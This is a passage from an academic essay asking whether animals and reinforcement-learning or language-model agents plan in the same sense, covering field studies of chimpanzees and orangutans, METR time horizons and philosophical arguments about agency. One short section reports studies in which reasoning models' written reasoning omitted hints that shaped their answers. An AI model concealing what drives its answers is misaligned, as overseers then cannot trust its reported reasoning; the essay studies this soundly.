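The gate that jams one time in five illustrates why this is enough. Suppose an agent will try the gate ten times but must first choose between two goals. Stepping left commits it to the goal that the gate opens at most k times, and stepping right to the goal that it opens more than k times. A good agent chooses the likelier goal. With k at 7, "more than 7" has a probability of about 0.68, so the agent steps right. With k at 8, "at most 8" has a probability of about 0.62, so it steps left. An observer who sees the agent switch at 8 out of 10 can infer that the gate opens about 80% of the time, without ever trying the gate. More attempts give a finer estimate. A higher δ makes the estimate less precise,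 because the agent may then choose the less likely goal and still perform well enough.

The agent's choices therefore contain the information in a world model, and an agent that pursues longer goals or fails less often must contain a more accurate model. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a depth of 1, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. It also doesn't apply to systems like DQN, which don't receive goals as inputs.

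The theorem shows that someone can recover a model from what the agent would do given every goal, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions without any forward search. Researchers would still need evidence like that from Sokoban to show that an agent searches.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that assuming success at all goals is also demanding, because general agents do not perform equally well at everything. It instead assumes only that an agent is very reliable at a particular set of short goals that depend on one transition. An observer can then recover the part of the agent's model that covers that transition, even if the agent fails at other goals. This version is closer to how real systems behave, and perhaps to how animals do, though no experimenter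 could test a jay on so many goals.

### How the causal evidence compares

The evidence that a represented future controls behaviour is currently stronger for some trained networks than for any of the animals recorded here. Researchers decoded a plan in the Sokoban agent and changed it, and the agent's behaviour changed to match in most levels. In the rhyming experiment, they chose the end point themselves. In rats, interventions have shown that the hippocampus and its ripples matter, but the evidence on particular sequences is correlational and conflicting. In chickadees, the decoded pattern relates to a past event and appears once the bird has arrived.

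Part of this gap comes from the methods. Experimenters record a few hundred of a rat's neurons and cannot return the animal to the same moment with one sequence altered. The lack of a decisive test is therefore weak evidence that rats do not plan. The success with networks does not generalize to all machines, because each result concerns one system on one kind of task. None of these studies recorded from scrub jays or ravens.

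Rats have also passed outcome devaluation tests, which the Sokoban agent would fail. The agent can change its route when the board changes, but none of its inputs indicate the current value of solving a level, and its weights stay fixed after training. It would keep planning routes to the targets even if its developers stopped rewarding it for putting boxes on them.

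## Observations of wild animals and deployed AI agents

Experimenters chose the tasks for the jays, ravens and rats, and developers chose the Sokoban agent's goal. Wild animals pursue their own goals over hours or days, against rivals and in changing conditions. Deployed AI agents also face longer and messier tasks than a puzzle. But observers have little control over what these animals and agents have already learned. What looks like a new plan may be a familiar routine, since an adult chimpanzee has woken up thousands of times and a language model has trained on a huge collection of text.

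Observation can also correct experiments that underestimate an animal's abilities. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) describes laboratory tests in which monkeys seemed to remember only a few food locations, and only briefly. Menzel and Junco then tested tamarins, which are small monkeys, on a schedule closer to natural foraging, with one new location a day. The tamarins learned each location in one trial and remembered up to 30 of them, some for up to 77 days. Field evidence on planning is scarce. Janmaat counted seven studies of future planning in captive chimpanzees and only one, her own, in wild chimpanzees.

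### Chimpanzees that leave early for figs

Chimpanzees compete with monkeys, hornbills and squirrels for ripe figs, so the figs disappear quickly. In *Wild chimpanzees plan their breakfast time, type, and location*, Janmaat, Polansky and colleagues (2014) tested whether chimpanzees allow for this. They followed five adult females in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire for 275 full days, during three periods when fruit was scarce, and recorded where each one slept and ate.

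The female chimpanzees left their nests earlier to eat figs only when the fig tree was far away, and they reached distant and nearby fig trees at about the same time. According to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*, they set out before sunrise on a fifth of these mornings. This was risky because they had young with them and leopards hunt on the forest floor. They left up to two hours later for some other foods, including a hard nut that no competing species can open.

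Janmaat reports that female chimpanzees that woke late did not stop at emptied fig trees before eating elsewhere. They should have done so if the explanation were simply that chimpanzees wake at varying times and only the early ones find figs left. Females also travelled faster towards figs than towards other breakfasts.

Learning is harder to exclude. A chimpanzee might have learned that leaving a certain place early leads to figs and leaving it late does not. Janmaat replies that the females had little chance to learn this, because a fig tree is empty after 1.9 feeding visits on average and the chimpanzees build their nests in a new place 98% of the time. This is strong evidence against a separate habit for each nest and tree, but weaker evidence against a general rule, such as leaving early whenever the remembered tree is far away and has figs. A model-free learner can apply what it has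 learned to new combinations, as DQN does with screens it has never seen. A chimpanzee following such a rule would still need to remember a tree it could not see and roughly how far away it was, but it would not need to compare the likely results of leaving early and leaving late.

The females also built their nests more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when it was figs. This effect remained after the researchers controlled for the distance between the last evening location and the breakfast tree, in case the females had been walking to the tree when darkness stopped them. It is better evidence of preparation than the early departures, because the females chose the nest site the evening before.

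Another of Janmaat's methods resembles an extinction test. Her team recorded when chimpanzees looked up into trees that had no fruit, which made up 38% of the trees they inspected. The colour or smell of fruit could not have prompted these inspections. The chimpanzees inspected empty trees more often when the trees belonged to a species that tends to fruit all at once, even after the researchers allowed for how common fruiting trees of that species were. The chimpanzees therefore seem to have had expectations about where food would be, which a planner needs but a simple learner can also have.

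Chimpanzees in another population gather tools before they reach a termite nest. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees* interprets this as a decision to visit a particular nest, but *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* claims only that the animals plan for a current need, such as hunger. The fig study may also show only planning for a current need, because nobody knows whether a female was already hungry for figs when she built her sleeping nest.

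### Orangutans that call towards tomorrow's route

Adult male orangutans with large cheek pads give long calls that carry more than a kilometre through the forest. A male faces in one direction throughout a call. In *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) analysed 1,169 calls by 15 males in Sumatra over 320 days. For each call, they measured the angle between the direction the male faced and the direction from the calling place to his later position. If the two directions were unrelated, this angle would average 90°.

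An hour after a male's first spontaneous call of the day, the median angle was 45°, and it stayed significantly below 90° for eight hours. The researchers also analysed 41 spontaneous calls that males gave in the evening, just before or after settling in their nests. These calls predicted the male's direction until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. The median angle for most of that day was between 50° and 63°. A male who ends up 1 km away at an angle of 50° has moved about 640 metres in the direction he called, so the prediction is useful but far from exact.

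In 18 cases, the male's evening call differed by more than 45° from the direction of his last hour's travel, so he could not have matched it simply by keeping to the same course. At seven the next morning, the median angle for these calls was 85°, hardly better than chance, but by one in the afternoon it had fallen to 37.5°. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that males often detour for food and then resume their announced direction.

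Other orangutans seem to use the calls. Thirteen females who had heard a male's evening call tended to set off towards it the next morning and stayed about as far from him as before. Seven males who had heard one moved further away.

A male could produce this pattern without imagining the next day. If a distant place attracts him, perhaps because females or ripe fruit are there, he may call towards it in the evening and still be attracted to it in the morning. He would need to remember a goal overnight, but not to compare routes or foresee his later needs. Van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge that a field study cannot identify the mechanism. Their evidence also comes largely from one animal, the dominant male, who gave 30 of the 41 evening calls.

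### A chimpanzee that stored stones

Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, threw stones at visitors. In 1997, after several days of unusually heavy throwing, keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, facing the visitors' area. A keeper then hid and watched him take stones from the moat before the zoo opened. The next year he began to break pieces off the concrete and add them to his piles.

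Mathias Osvath published these observations in 2009. He argued that an animal planning for a future state must be in a different state of mind from the one it will be in later, a criterion that *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* quotes. Santino seemed to meet this criterion, because he was calm when he collected stones and agitated when he threw them. His case is relevant to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis and, unlike the caching studies, does not involve food.

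Critics replied that nobody had recorded how the first piles formed. Santino might have left stones on the shore for some other reason and then found them useful when visitors arrived. If throwing at visitors was rewarding, collecting stones could have gained value in the same way as opening the gate. He repeated the behaviour for years, so he had plenty of time to learn.

In 2010, Osvath and Karvonen watched Santino from the start of the visitor season to see how the behaviour began. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports that visitors at first backed away whenever he made an aggressive display, so he did not throw. On the second day, after a group had left, he fetched hay from indoors, put it down 8 metres from the visitors' area and placed pieces of concrete under it. When the group returned an hour later, he threw one without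 any display.

The researchers and keepers had never seen him hide anything there, so past success with hay cannot explain that first hiding. He sometimes brought out hay to rest on, and he may not have brought this hay out to hide anything, but he then put the concrete under it. Later hidings are weaker evidence because by then he had thrown from the hay successfully.

Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them hidden. They calculated that this was very unlikely if each projectile had an even chance of being hidden. But Santino often left several in one place, so hiding 35 projectiles did not take 35 separate decisions. His displays differed more clearly between visible and hidden projectiles. He displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, and before none of eight with hidden ones. These observations come from a single chimpanzee,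 who stopped throwing the following year after a hip injury.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Developers of language models have much better records of what their systems learned from, although outsiders rarely see these records. Until 2024, the best-known use of RL on these models was to improve single replies according to human ratings. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. In 2025, the company said it had also used RL on real programming tasks to train the model behind its coding agent, Codex.

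In training of this kind, the model reads a task and writes a command, such as one that opens a file. A computer runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model continues until it finishes or runs out of time, and a program then scores the outcome, for example by testing whether the code works. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one way to turn such scores into learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage that compares its reward rᵢ with the group's:

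advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything in the failures less likely. Opening the right file earns no reward by itself, but it becomes more likely because it often occurs in attempts that succeed. Monte Carlo control assigns credit similarly.

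By Butlin's definition, a language model trained with RL on long tasks is an agent. During this training, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, and it receives a score for the whole sequence. Butlin found these features missing from training on text alone. By his definition, the model remains an agent after its developers stop training it and release it.

Some models that behave in much the same way would not qualify. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by training other models to imitate text that R1 had produced. This training was supervised learning, so the smaller models resemble the copy of the gate agent.

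Butlin also described how a model could take instrumental actions by looking ahead. A chatbot that has learned to predict how people respond could work out where each possible reply would lead and choose the best one, if it could also judge the outcomes. Language models learn a great deal about the consequences of events and actions, but RL on long tasks does not ensure that they use this knowledge to compare possible outcomes before acting.

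### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software and research engineering. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with extra money for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to the models and fitted a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

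P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also uses this curve to estimate the horizon at 80% success. In February 2026, its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.53 and a success rate of about 66% on four-hour tasks.

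GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR data accessed on October 6, 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). A correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The highest value in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026.

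METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even the larger task set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With so few failures, researchers cannot tell where a model's limit lies.

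### Whether a long horizon requires planning

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how far ahead the model plans. An agent might finish a 12-hour task in much less time, and might never plan beyond its next command.

Greater reliability alone can lengthen an agent's horizon. If each step of a long task succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 693. An agent could make the same gain by catching and fixing nine in ten of its mistakes, for example by running a test and reading the error message. Its horizon would grow tenfold, as the gate learner's did when γ changed from 0.9 to 0.99, without any change in how the agent chooses what to do next.

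METR's figures do not exactly fit a constant risk of failure per hour of a task. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 4 hours 40 minutes for the first Opus 4.6 estimate, but METR estimated about an hour. The model evidently fails on some fairly short tasks and succeeds on some very long ones, so length is not the only thing that makes a task hard for it. It may have practised work similar to some of the long tasks, and some of the short ones may need an unfamiliar idea.

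In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave the models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total, so it had nothing to plan. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were perfect on the first turn, so better execution alone can make long tasks possible. Models also made more mistakes once their record contained earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

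In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave three language models formal planning problems, in which the model had to write out a complete sequence of actions that would reach a goal. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional program that searches for plans. The researchers then replaced the names in the problems with meaningless ones. This leaves the structure of a problem unchanged, so it should not matter to a program like LAMA, but all three language models did worse, so familiar words had evidently helped them. The drop was smaller than in earlier models, which suggests that later models may depend less on familiar names. Memorized routines alone would also not easily explain the problems the models still solved.

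These models wrote plans without acting on them, whereas METR's agents act and see the results. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that agents with long horizons do some planning, but a horizon in hours does not measure how much. A long horizon also does not meet Dung's behavioural test, which is whether a system gives up smaller short-term goals for a long-term one. METR's tasks usually have one goal, with no competing short-term goal for the agent to give up.

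### Whether written plans govern what agents do

Coding agents often write a list of steps, mark each one as done and revise the list when something fails. Jays and chimpanzees leave no such record. The list can influence the agent because it becomes part of the text the agent reads before each action. But a model trained on many project plans could also write a plausible list just because such tasks usually begin with one, and then act as it would have without it.

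Researchers can test whether written reasoning controls what a model does by changing the text, much as they changed the planned rhyme inside Claude. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning, or cut it short, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some kinds of question but usually stayed the same on others. Written reasoning can therefore control what a model does, but it does not always do so.

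An agent's written reasoning can also omit information that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Both studies used questions with short answers rather than tasks that last for hours. A long task may make a model depend more on its notes, because it has to keep track of more than it can easily work out again. An experimenter could test whether a plan guides an agent's work by replacing one step on its list with a different step that would also reach the goal. If the agent followed the new step and adjusted the later ones to fit, the plan would be guiding its work, but if it kept to its original route, the list would be closer to a commentary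 on that work.

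## Whether animals and reinforcement learning agents plan in the same sense

Dung groups scrub jays with RL agents because both fit his description of planning. The argument behind this grouping has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To plan is to select actions, through learning, for their contribution to later goals.
2. Jays select actions in this way.
3. RL agents select actions in this way.
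4. Therefore, jays and RL agents plan in the same sense.

A difference in mechanism would not by itself defeat the argument. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, though they work differently, and Dung wants an account of agency that covers both brains and computers. But the argument fails if its first premise defines planning poorly, or if "for their contribution" means different things in different premises.

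### Two readings of the definition

On the historical reading of the first premise, learning selects an action for its contribution to a goal when the learner tends to repeat the action because earlier actions of the same kind led to reward. Natural selection similarly favoured hearts because they pumped blood. On the forward-looking reading, the agent selects the action because it represents what the action will contribute to the goal. The gate learner meets the definition only on the historical reading, whereas R-Max, which searches through a model it has learned, meets it on both.

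The historical reading makes the first premise a poor definition of planning. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes two players that make the same moves in a game. One works out each move from the rules with the minimax algorithm, which finds the move with the best guaranteed result, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. Under the historical reading, if the table was learned, the table player is a planner and the minimax player is not, because it has learned nothing, even though most people would say the opposite.

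Dung's wording shifts between the two readings. He writes that a planning system "must understand that achieving a certain outcome might be good for it" because of what that outcome makes possible later. This requirement is forward-looking, but he then counts RL systems as planners because their training favours cumulative reward, which is a fact about their history. Butlin is more careful with the related word "goal", saying that his account of goals is not meant to explain the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals.

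Dung could reply that he means "understand" in a weak sense. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict or explain what it does, and he could treat understanding the same way. However, attributing understanding to the gate learner gives a wrong prediction. Someone who understood that the gate was useful only for reaching the food would leave it shut once the food became worthless, but the gate learner opens it.

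Dung also argues that planning adds to agency because it helps a system detach itself from the inputs of its current situation. Learned values let the gate learner pass up the nearest reward, but its choice still depends entirely on the values it has stored for its current state, whereas an agent that searches can evaluate states it has not reached. Dung's argument therefore also supports the forward-looking reading.

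### How well jays and RL agents fit each reading

On the historical reading, the third premise is well supported, because training by RL usually produces a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, with exceptions such as the bandit learner. On the forward-looking reading, the premise is true of R-Max and AlphaGo, largely true of the Sokoban network, and false of the gate learner. The results vary because "RL agent" describes how a system learned, and systems trained by RL differ in how they choose.

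Jays fit the historical reading because they learned to prefer the hiding place that later gave them food. The main evidence that scrub jays fit the forward-looking reading comes from Raby's experiments, but an unlearned rule could explain those results equally well. The second premise is therefore well supported on the historical reading and unproven on the forward-looking one.

If we read all the premises historically, the argument works, but it shows only that jays and RL agents share a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. Few people would dispute this, and it is a weaker claim than "planning" suggests. The forward-looking reading gives a more interesting conclusion, but it requires evidence about jays that nobody has.

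Better evidence about jays would not necessarily show that they and RL agents plan in the same sense. If jays turn out to be model-free learners, which credit an act of hiding with the food they later recover, they would closely resemble simple RL agents such as DQN. But they would share a sensitivity to instrumental value, and neither would be searching forwards. If jays do search forwards, they resemble R-Max or AlphaGo, but choose differently from DQN, the simplest of Dung's machine examples.

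The comparison would still make sense if animals were themselves RL agents. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats it as plausible that humans have an RL architecture, though he calls it an open empirical question whether they do. He says that deliberation and planning in complex agents arise from this architecture, in which biology or a designer fixes what counts as reward and the agent learns which actions bring it. This would be a deep similarity between a jay and DQN. But Sripada attributes planning to complex RL agents, so a simple one could share the architecture without being able to plan.

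*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) also starts from RL but fully adopts the forward-looking reading, defining planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment", which excludes model-free learners. It argues against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who connects planning with commitment. On Bratman's account, a person who decides to have dinner in town stops deliberating about whether to go and starts working out how to get there. According to the abstract, a model-based agent instead selects ends and means together, because each sequence it simulates contains both the steps and their result.

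If Bratman is right about people, their planning involves more than forward search because they also settle on a course of action. An agent that builds a new search tree after every move can choose each move without doing so. A male orangutan that returns to the course he called out the evening before behaves more like someone with a settled plan, though a lasting attraction to one place could also explain this.

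### Forward search and acting for reasons

Butlin argued in 2023 that agents using forward search can act for reasons because they represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions" (quoted in Dung), given their goals. For example, R-Max represents the fact that the gate leads to food and uses it to choose, whereas the table-based gate learner doesn't represent this fact.

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* illustrates the difference with a person who oversleeps. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away. If he goes to a doctor because he constantly oversleeps, the oversleeping is a consideration he acts on. For the gate learner, the fact that the gate leads to food is like the oversleeping in the lecture case, because it explains the behaviour through its past effect on a stored number. R-Max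 uses this fact in its calculation, which is closer to the visit to the doctor. It is harder to say whether R-Max also takes the fact to favour opening the gate, as an agent acting for a reason would.

Dung replies that Butlin has shown only goal-directed control, which Dung already includes in another dimension of agency. Philosophers usually require more than this for acting for a reason. For instance, when a person reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the results of possible arm movements using representations that she cannot reflect on or experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, these calculations would count as acting for a reason.

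Dung proposes two conditions that would together be enough. The first is that the system has beliefs, which he describes as informational states that are sufficiently separate from its motives, can combine with one another and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. The second is that it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and approve or reject them. R-Max partly meets the first condition, because it stores the fact that the gate leads to food separately from the food's value. Dung thinks that some current or near-future model-based systems might have beliefs in this sense. But R-Max doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't reflect on whether the food is worth pursuing.

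This reply identifies a more demanding ability that forward search does not provide. It does not show that Butlin is wrong, because Dung leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in some other way. Butlin also accepts that philosophers often have something more demanding in mind. If acting for reasons required reflection, rats and jays would probably not do it either, however well they searched.

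Butlin and Dung may also be starting from different views of what a reason is. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, defends the view that all reasons are facts, against the view that they are mental states. Butlin's wording suits the first view, while Dung assumes that reasons are mental states or that mental states represent them. Deciding between these views would not settle the dispute, because even if the reason for opening the gate is a fact about the gate, we still have to say what it takes for an agent to act on that fact. Butlin and Dung still agree that an agent that searches forwards has an ability that a table-based learner lacks.

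Ashton and Franklin argued in 2025 that even model-free agents can have fast, intuitive intentions. People often act intentionally without working out the consequences, as an experienced driver does when changing gear, so a lack of explicit planning need not rule out intent. But the driver can also stop and think about what she is doing, whereas a typical model-free agent can only look up an action. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives a reason to say that a model-free jay and a DQN agent both act intentionally, but no reason to say that they plan.

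In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that some actions happen because the agent is aware of reasons for them, and that others are purposive without any such awareness. Philosophers who explain action by historical facts and those who explain it by beliefs and desires usually think they are disagreeing about the same thing. Butterfill thinks they describe different kinds of explanation, and that neither fits every case. If he is right, the historical and forward-looking readings can both describe real ways of acting for a goal, and the sameness argument goes wrong by treating them as the same.

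### AlphaGo's simulated games

AlphaGo is a better candidate for planning than DQN. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, assesses AlphaGo by the standards comparative psychologists use to judge whether an animal has solved a problem by insight. The two most important abilities are mental scenario building, which means working through possible actions before trying them, and domain-general understanding, such as knowing that a rigid box can hold a candle even if it usually holds tacks.

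Halina argues that AlphaGo's search is a form of scenario building. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo builds a tree of positions, but it also evaluates new positions by quickly playing the game out to the end. After many simulations, it plays the move the search visited most often, which is less sensitive to outliers than choosing the move with the highest estimated value.

AlphaGo can use its search to reject a move it has never played, and the search is designed to explore moves that its training did not favor. DQN's stored values give it no comparable way to test a move in advance.

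AlphaGo does not have the second ability. Its networks take in a board of 19 by 19 lines and learned from games played under one set of rules. Human players can usually adjust at once to a variant such as Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot play such variants successfully. AlphaZero can learn several games, but it has to train on each one, and what it learns about shogi does not help it play Go.

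Halina contrasts this with insight in animals. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and a bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it underfoot and reach down for more. One raven pecked at the string a few times and then performed the six-step cycle at least five times in a row without an error, on its first trial. It may have simulated the sequence beforehand, or seeing the food rise with each pull may have been enough to keep it pulling.

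A New Caledonian crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Researchers later found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have been using an evolved routine. This doubt weakens Halina's contrast between such birds and AlphaGo, because it is not certain that the birds have the domain-general understanding that AlphaGo lacks. AlphaGo compares sequences of moves before it acts, but it cannot use this ability outside Go. Ravens have solved problems outside their usual habits, but nobody has shown that they compare sequences of actions.

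### Whether planning requires mental time travel

Tulving designed the spoon test to look for mental time travel, or imagining oneself in a past or future event. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, give mental time travel a central place in human foresight. They classify memory systems by how flexibly each lets an animal prepare for the future. They consider episodic memory the most flexible and regard it as part of mental time travel. A person can combine elements of remembered events to imagine one that has never happened, such as a wedding on a beach she has visited only in winter.

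Suddendorf has continued to defend a large gap between humans and other animals. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of his book with Redshaw and Adam Bulley, reports that other animals cannot travel mentally in time, or at least "not to the degree that we humans do it". If the difference is one of degree, some animals may plan a little in the way humans do.

People can plan without mental time travel. Someone who knows that the shops are closed on Sunday can buy milk on Saturday without picturing Sunday's breakfast. Requiring mental time travel therefore fits one human way of planning better than it fits planning in general. If planning did require it, the first premise of the sameness argument would fail. AlphaGo represents future board positions, but nothing suggests that it imagines itself in the future, and jays cannot report what they imagine.

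The point about flexibility does not depend on what an animal experiences, because an experimenter can test how many different futures a bird can prepare for without asking whether it pictures any of them. *Mental travels and the cognitive basis of language* uses "mental travel" more broadly, and argues from behaviour and brain recordings that some form of it exists in rodents and may be very old. On this view, the hippocampal activity that sweeps ahead of a rat's position could be a simple form of mental travel, although the recordings do not show that the rat imagines being there.

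Ainslie (2007), in *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, argues that foresight needs adequate incentive as well as scenarios constructed from memories. A jay that has just eaten its fill of peanuts needs some present motive to hide more for tomorrow, even if it foresees that it will want them. Learned values can supply this motive without an imagined scenario, because the learned value of hiding a peanut affects the jay now, although the reward comes later. Preparing for a future need therefore does not show that an animal has imagined it.

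### Seven systems and five questions

The table separates abilities that are often grouped together as "planning". "Not shown" means experiments have not established the ability, and "no" means the system's design or its failures are evidence that the system lacks it.

| System | Represents outcomes? | Compares sequences before acting? | Serves a need not now felt? | Transfers to new tasks? | Over what span? |
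|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner (the gate agent) | Only the amount of reward to expect | No | Does not apply, as its needs never change | No | Steps, depending on γ |
| Tree-search agent (AlphaGo) | Yes, as positions and results | Yes | Does not apply | No, not even to variants of Go | Moves, up to the end of a game |
| Sokoban network | Yes, as future movements of itself and the boxes | Partly, as it replaces poor routes | Does not apply | To new levels of the same game | Moves within one level |
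| Language-model agent | Sometimes, as with a planned rhyme | Not shown in long tasks | It can prepare for a user's later need; needs of its own not shown | Widely, but less well when names are unfamiliar | Tasks that take people hours |
| Rat | Yes, as changes to a food's value affect its choices | Possibly, as brain activity runs down both paths | Not shown | To new routes in a familiar place | Seconds |
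| Scrub jay | Disputed | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown beyond storing food | Overnight in Raby's test |
| Raven | Disputed | Not shown | Not shown | To tool use and bartering, after training | Up to 17 hours |

No column separates all the animals from all the machines. In the first column, the Sokoban network is more like the rat than like the gate agent, although both machines learned by model-free RL. The entries for jays and ravens are the most uncertain because researchers have neither inspected their mechanisms nor given them a devaluation test in these tasks.

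Stored values are also representations of a kind, which complicates the first column. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue that the value estimates in RL stand for the expected outcomes of actions. The gate learner represents how much reward to expect, but not what the reward is or how it comes about. Rusanen and colleagues add that an agent with a forward model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, can evaluate options it has never tried. What an agent represents therefore affects what it can do in a new situation.

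A "yes" for jays in the third column would mean that they can serve future needs, but that would not by itself distinguish them from a model-free learner whose hunger varies. Simulated jays whose hunger rises and falls can learn to store food they do not currently want, without representing how hungry they will be later. The column does not apply to three of the machines because their designers gave them a fixed reward, which a designer could change.

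The fourth column measures something closer to what Suddendorf and Corballis mean by flexibility, and language-model agents score highest on it. But these agents have learned from an enormous range of human writing, so a task that is new to a raven may be familiar to them. Transfer across many tasks is a real ability, but it can come from broad learning as well as from working out the consequences of actions in an unfamiliar situation.

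### Steps, days and working hours

Dung scores a system higher on planning the further ahead it can plan, but the last column can't be used to rank all seven systems this way because its entries measure different things. A step is one decision by the agent, and its length depends on how the designer divides up time. Suppose an agent acts once a second with γ at 0.99, which gives it a horizon of about 100 steps. If the designer lets it act twice a second and wants later rewards to count for as much as before, γ has to become the square root of 0.99, or about 0.995. The horizon is now about 200 steps, but it still covers about 100 seconds.

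A number of steps can also describe either how far ahead the agent counts rewards or how far ahead it searches. Rusanen and colleagues point out that an agent can make the best choice by looking one step ahead if it already has accurate values for the states it could reach next. An agent standing before 229 gates could look just beyond the first one, find a high stored value there, and go through. It would search only one step ahead, even though the reward that justifies its choice is 230 actions away.

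Days may pass between preparing and benefiting with only a few relevant decisions. A raven that saves a stone for 17 hours has to take it, keep it and use it, but may spend much of that time asleep or doing something else. If the raven does not lose the stone, a longer delay mainly demands more memory.

Human working hours, the unit of METR's time horizon, describe the size of a task and not how far ahead the agent looks.

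These measures can produce different rankings. Suppose a language-model agent issues 150 commands in an hour and finishes a programming task that would take a person 12 hours, a gate agent takes 230 actions in a fraction of a second, and a raven saves a stone for 17 hours. The gate agent ranks first by number of actions, the raven by elapsed time, and the language-model agent by human working time, since a person could open the gates or carry the stone in minutes. No conversion between the units would settle the order, because each measure leaves out something that another includes.

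Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. Dung could accept this and compare planning spans only within one frame, for example by comparing ravens with apes on the same delay. Under his cautious rule for comparing whole systems, one literally has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. He could apply the same rule within planning, so that one system plans further than another only if it does at least as well on every measure of span and better on some. He then couldn't rank the gate agent, the raven and the language-model agent against one another, which conflicts with his assumption that each of his dimensions is unified.

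## What planning shows about intelligence and moral status

If planning correlates as strongly with general intelligence as Dung expects, it could serve as a marker, a feature that is easier to test for than the property it indicates. A marker is less informative the more often systems have it without having the property.

### How much a passed test shows

Suppose that 20 out of 100 systems are intelligent, and that 90% of these, or 18, pass some test of planning. If 60% of the other 80 systems also pass, 66 systems pass in total and only 27% of them are intelligent. If only 5% of the others pass, 22 systems pass and 82% of them are intelligent. With f as the share of unintelligent systems that pass, the calculation is:

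P(intelligent | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

These numbers are invented, but they show that a test can be poor evidence of intelligence even if nearly every intelligent system passes it. Failing the easier test would be more informative, because only two of the 34 systems that fail it, or about 6%, are intelligent.

Learned sensitivity to instrumental value is like the easier test. Dung expects to find it in all mammals and many other animals, and the gate learner has it while storing only three numbers. If every system in a group has this sensitivity, finding it in one of them leaves the probability that the system is intelligent at 20%. Its absence would be more informative, because a system that could never learn to take one step in order to take a later one would fail at most everyday tasks.

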